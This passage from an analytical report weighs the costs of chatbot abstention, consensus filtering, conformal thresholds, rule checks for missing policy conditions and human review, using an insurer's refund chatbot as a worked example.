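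Sinha and McDonald (2026) measured the same trade-off within each of 13 models in *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports*. They gave each model two worked examples of answerable questions, then added a third example whose correct response was to abstain. With the third example, the models refused a total of 272 answerable questions they had previously answered. About three-quarters of those earlier answers (207) had been good. The third example also removed 73 false answers but introduced 18 new ones, a net reduction of 55.

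The models therefore lost nearly four good answers for each false answer they avoided. By the cost rule, and ignoring the weaker answers that the models also withdrew, the instruction is worthwhile if a false answer costs more than about five times as much as a refusal. It would suit the insurer's refund questions and roughly break even for opening hours. However, one model, LLaMA 4 Scout, accounted for 34 of the 55. The rate of false answers fell in only 7 of the 13 models, while needless refusals rose in 12, so a developer would have to test the instruction on the model in use.

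Sinha and McDonald found a better trade-off between false answers and needless refusals when they kept a model's answer only if enough of the other 12 models had also answered. Without worked examples, this lowered the rate of false answers by 4 percentage points and raised the rate of needless refusals by 1 point, or about six fewer false answers and five more needless refusals per model. The method requires 13 model calls per question, which might be affordable for a small high-risk group but not for all traffic. The researchers chose the cut-offs and measured the results on different reports from the same test collection.

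A strict conformal target can still leave most answers empty, even with a newer writing model. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) applied a 95% target to GPT-6 Luna with a search agent. On real Google searches, 65% of its answers were fully supported before filtering. After filtering, only 17% of the answers still contained anything, and 89% of those were fully supported. Out of 1,000 questions, the number with a fully supported, non-empty answer would fall from about 653 to 154. The test used only 60 questions, and GPT-6 Luna also judged the support.

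These tests used fixed questions, so they can't measure what people do after a refusal. Suppose the insurer withholds 100 answers, 5 of which would have been wrong. If 40 of the customers turn to web pages that are wrong 20% of the time, the refusals raise the number of misinformed customers from 5 to 8, even if staff answer the other 60 correctly.

Refusing to answer a health question could also delay urgent care. Google's overviews lacked citations almost three times as often for high-risk health questions as for low-risk ones, so a rule that withholds every uncited answer would block a larger share of answers to high-risk questions. When a question may involve an emergency, the system should at least show a message written in advance by clinicians that explains when and how to get help.

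### Required conditions and human review

The main objection to relying on stricter thresholds is that they can't catch the omitted exception. Even at a threshold of 0.99, the chatbot could withhold many sound answers and still promise a full refund to a customer who has made an insurance claim.

Routing makes it easier to run a separate check for missing conditions. The insurer's staff can write a short list of conditions for each high-risk intent, rather than asking a model to find every condition in every source. The system then checks each refund reply for the 14-day limit and the exception, whatever the reply's support score, and either adds whichever is missing or asks the customer about it. This avoids flagging harmless omissions, but staff have to update the list whenever the policy changes. The system would also skip the check for a misrouted refund question.

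For a few types of question, the insurer could skip the generated answer and display its own wording, with the promise and the exception together. This resembles the CERN assistant's use of the appointment database. It is less convenient for the customer, who has to apply the rule to her own case, but it prevents the model from leaving out a condition.

Using a larger verifier for high-risk questions may not help much. Chen and colleagues found that a small entailment classifier matched or beat language models at scoring claims in biographies, with much less computation. Larger versions of the same language model didn't consistently score claims better than smaller ones.

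The remaining option, human review, may be cheaper than it seems. Suppose again that a referral costs the insurer C$8 and a wrong refund answer costs C$800. Sending all 450 correctly routed questions to staff would cost C$3,600. Under the strict threshold, the 4.5 expected errors among those questions would also cost C$3,600, and the insurer would still have to pay for every question the threshold withholds. At these costs, a 1% error rate isn't low enough to justify automatic answers unless staff are slow, scarce or often wrong.

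Reviewers make mistakes, as the human assessors at TREC did. They will probably work faster if they see the cited page, the unsupported claim and any missing condition, not just the customer's question. They should also review a random sample of high-risk answers that passed every check, to find errors the checks miss.
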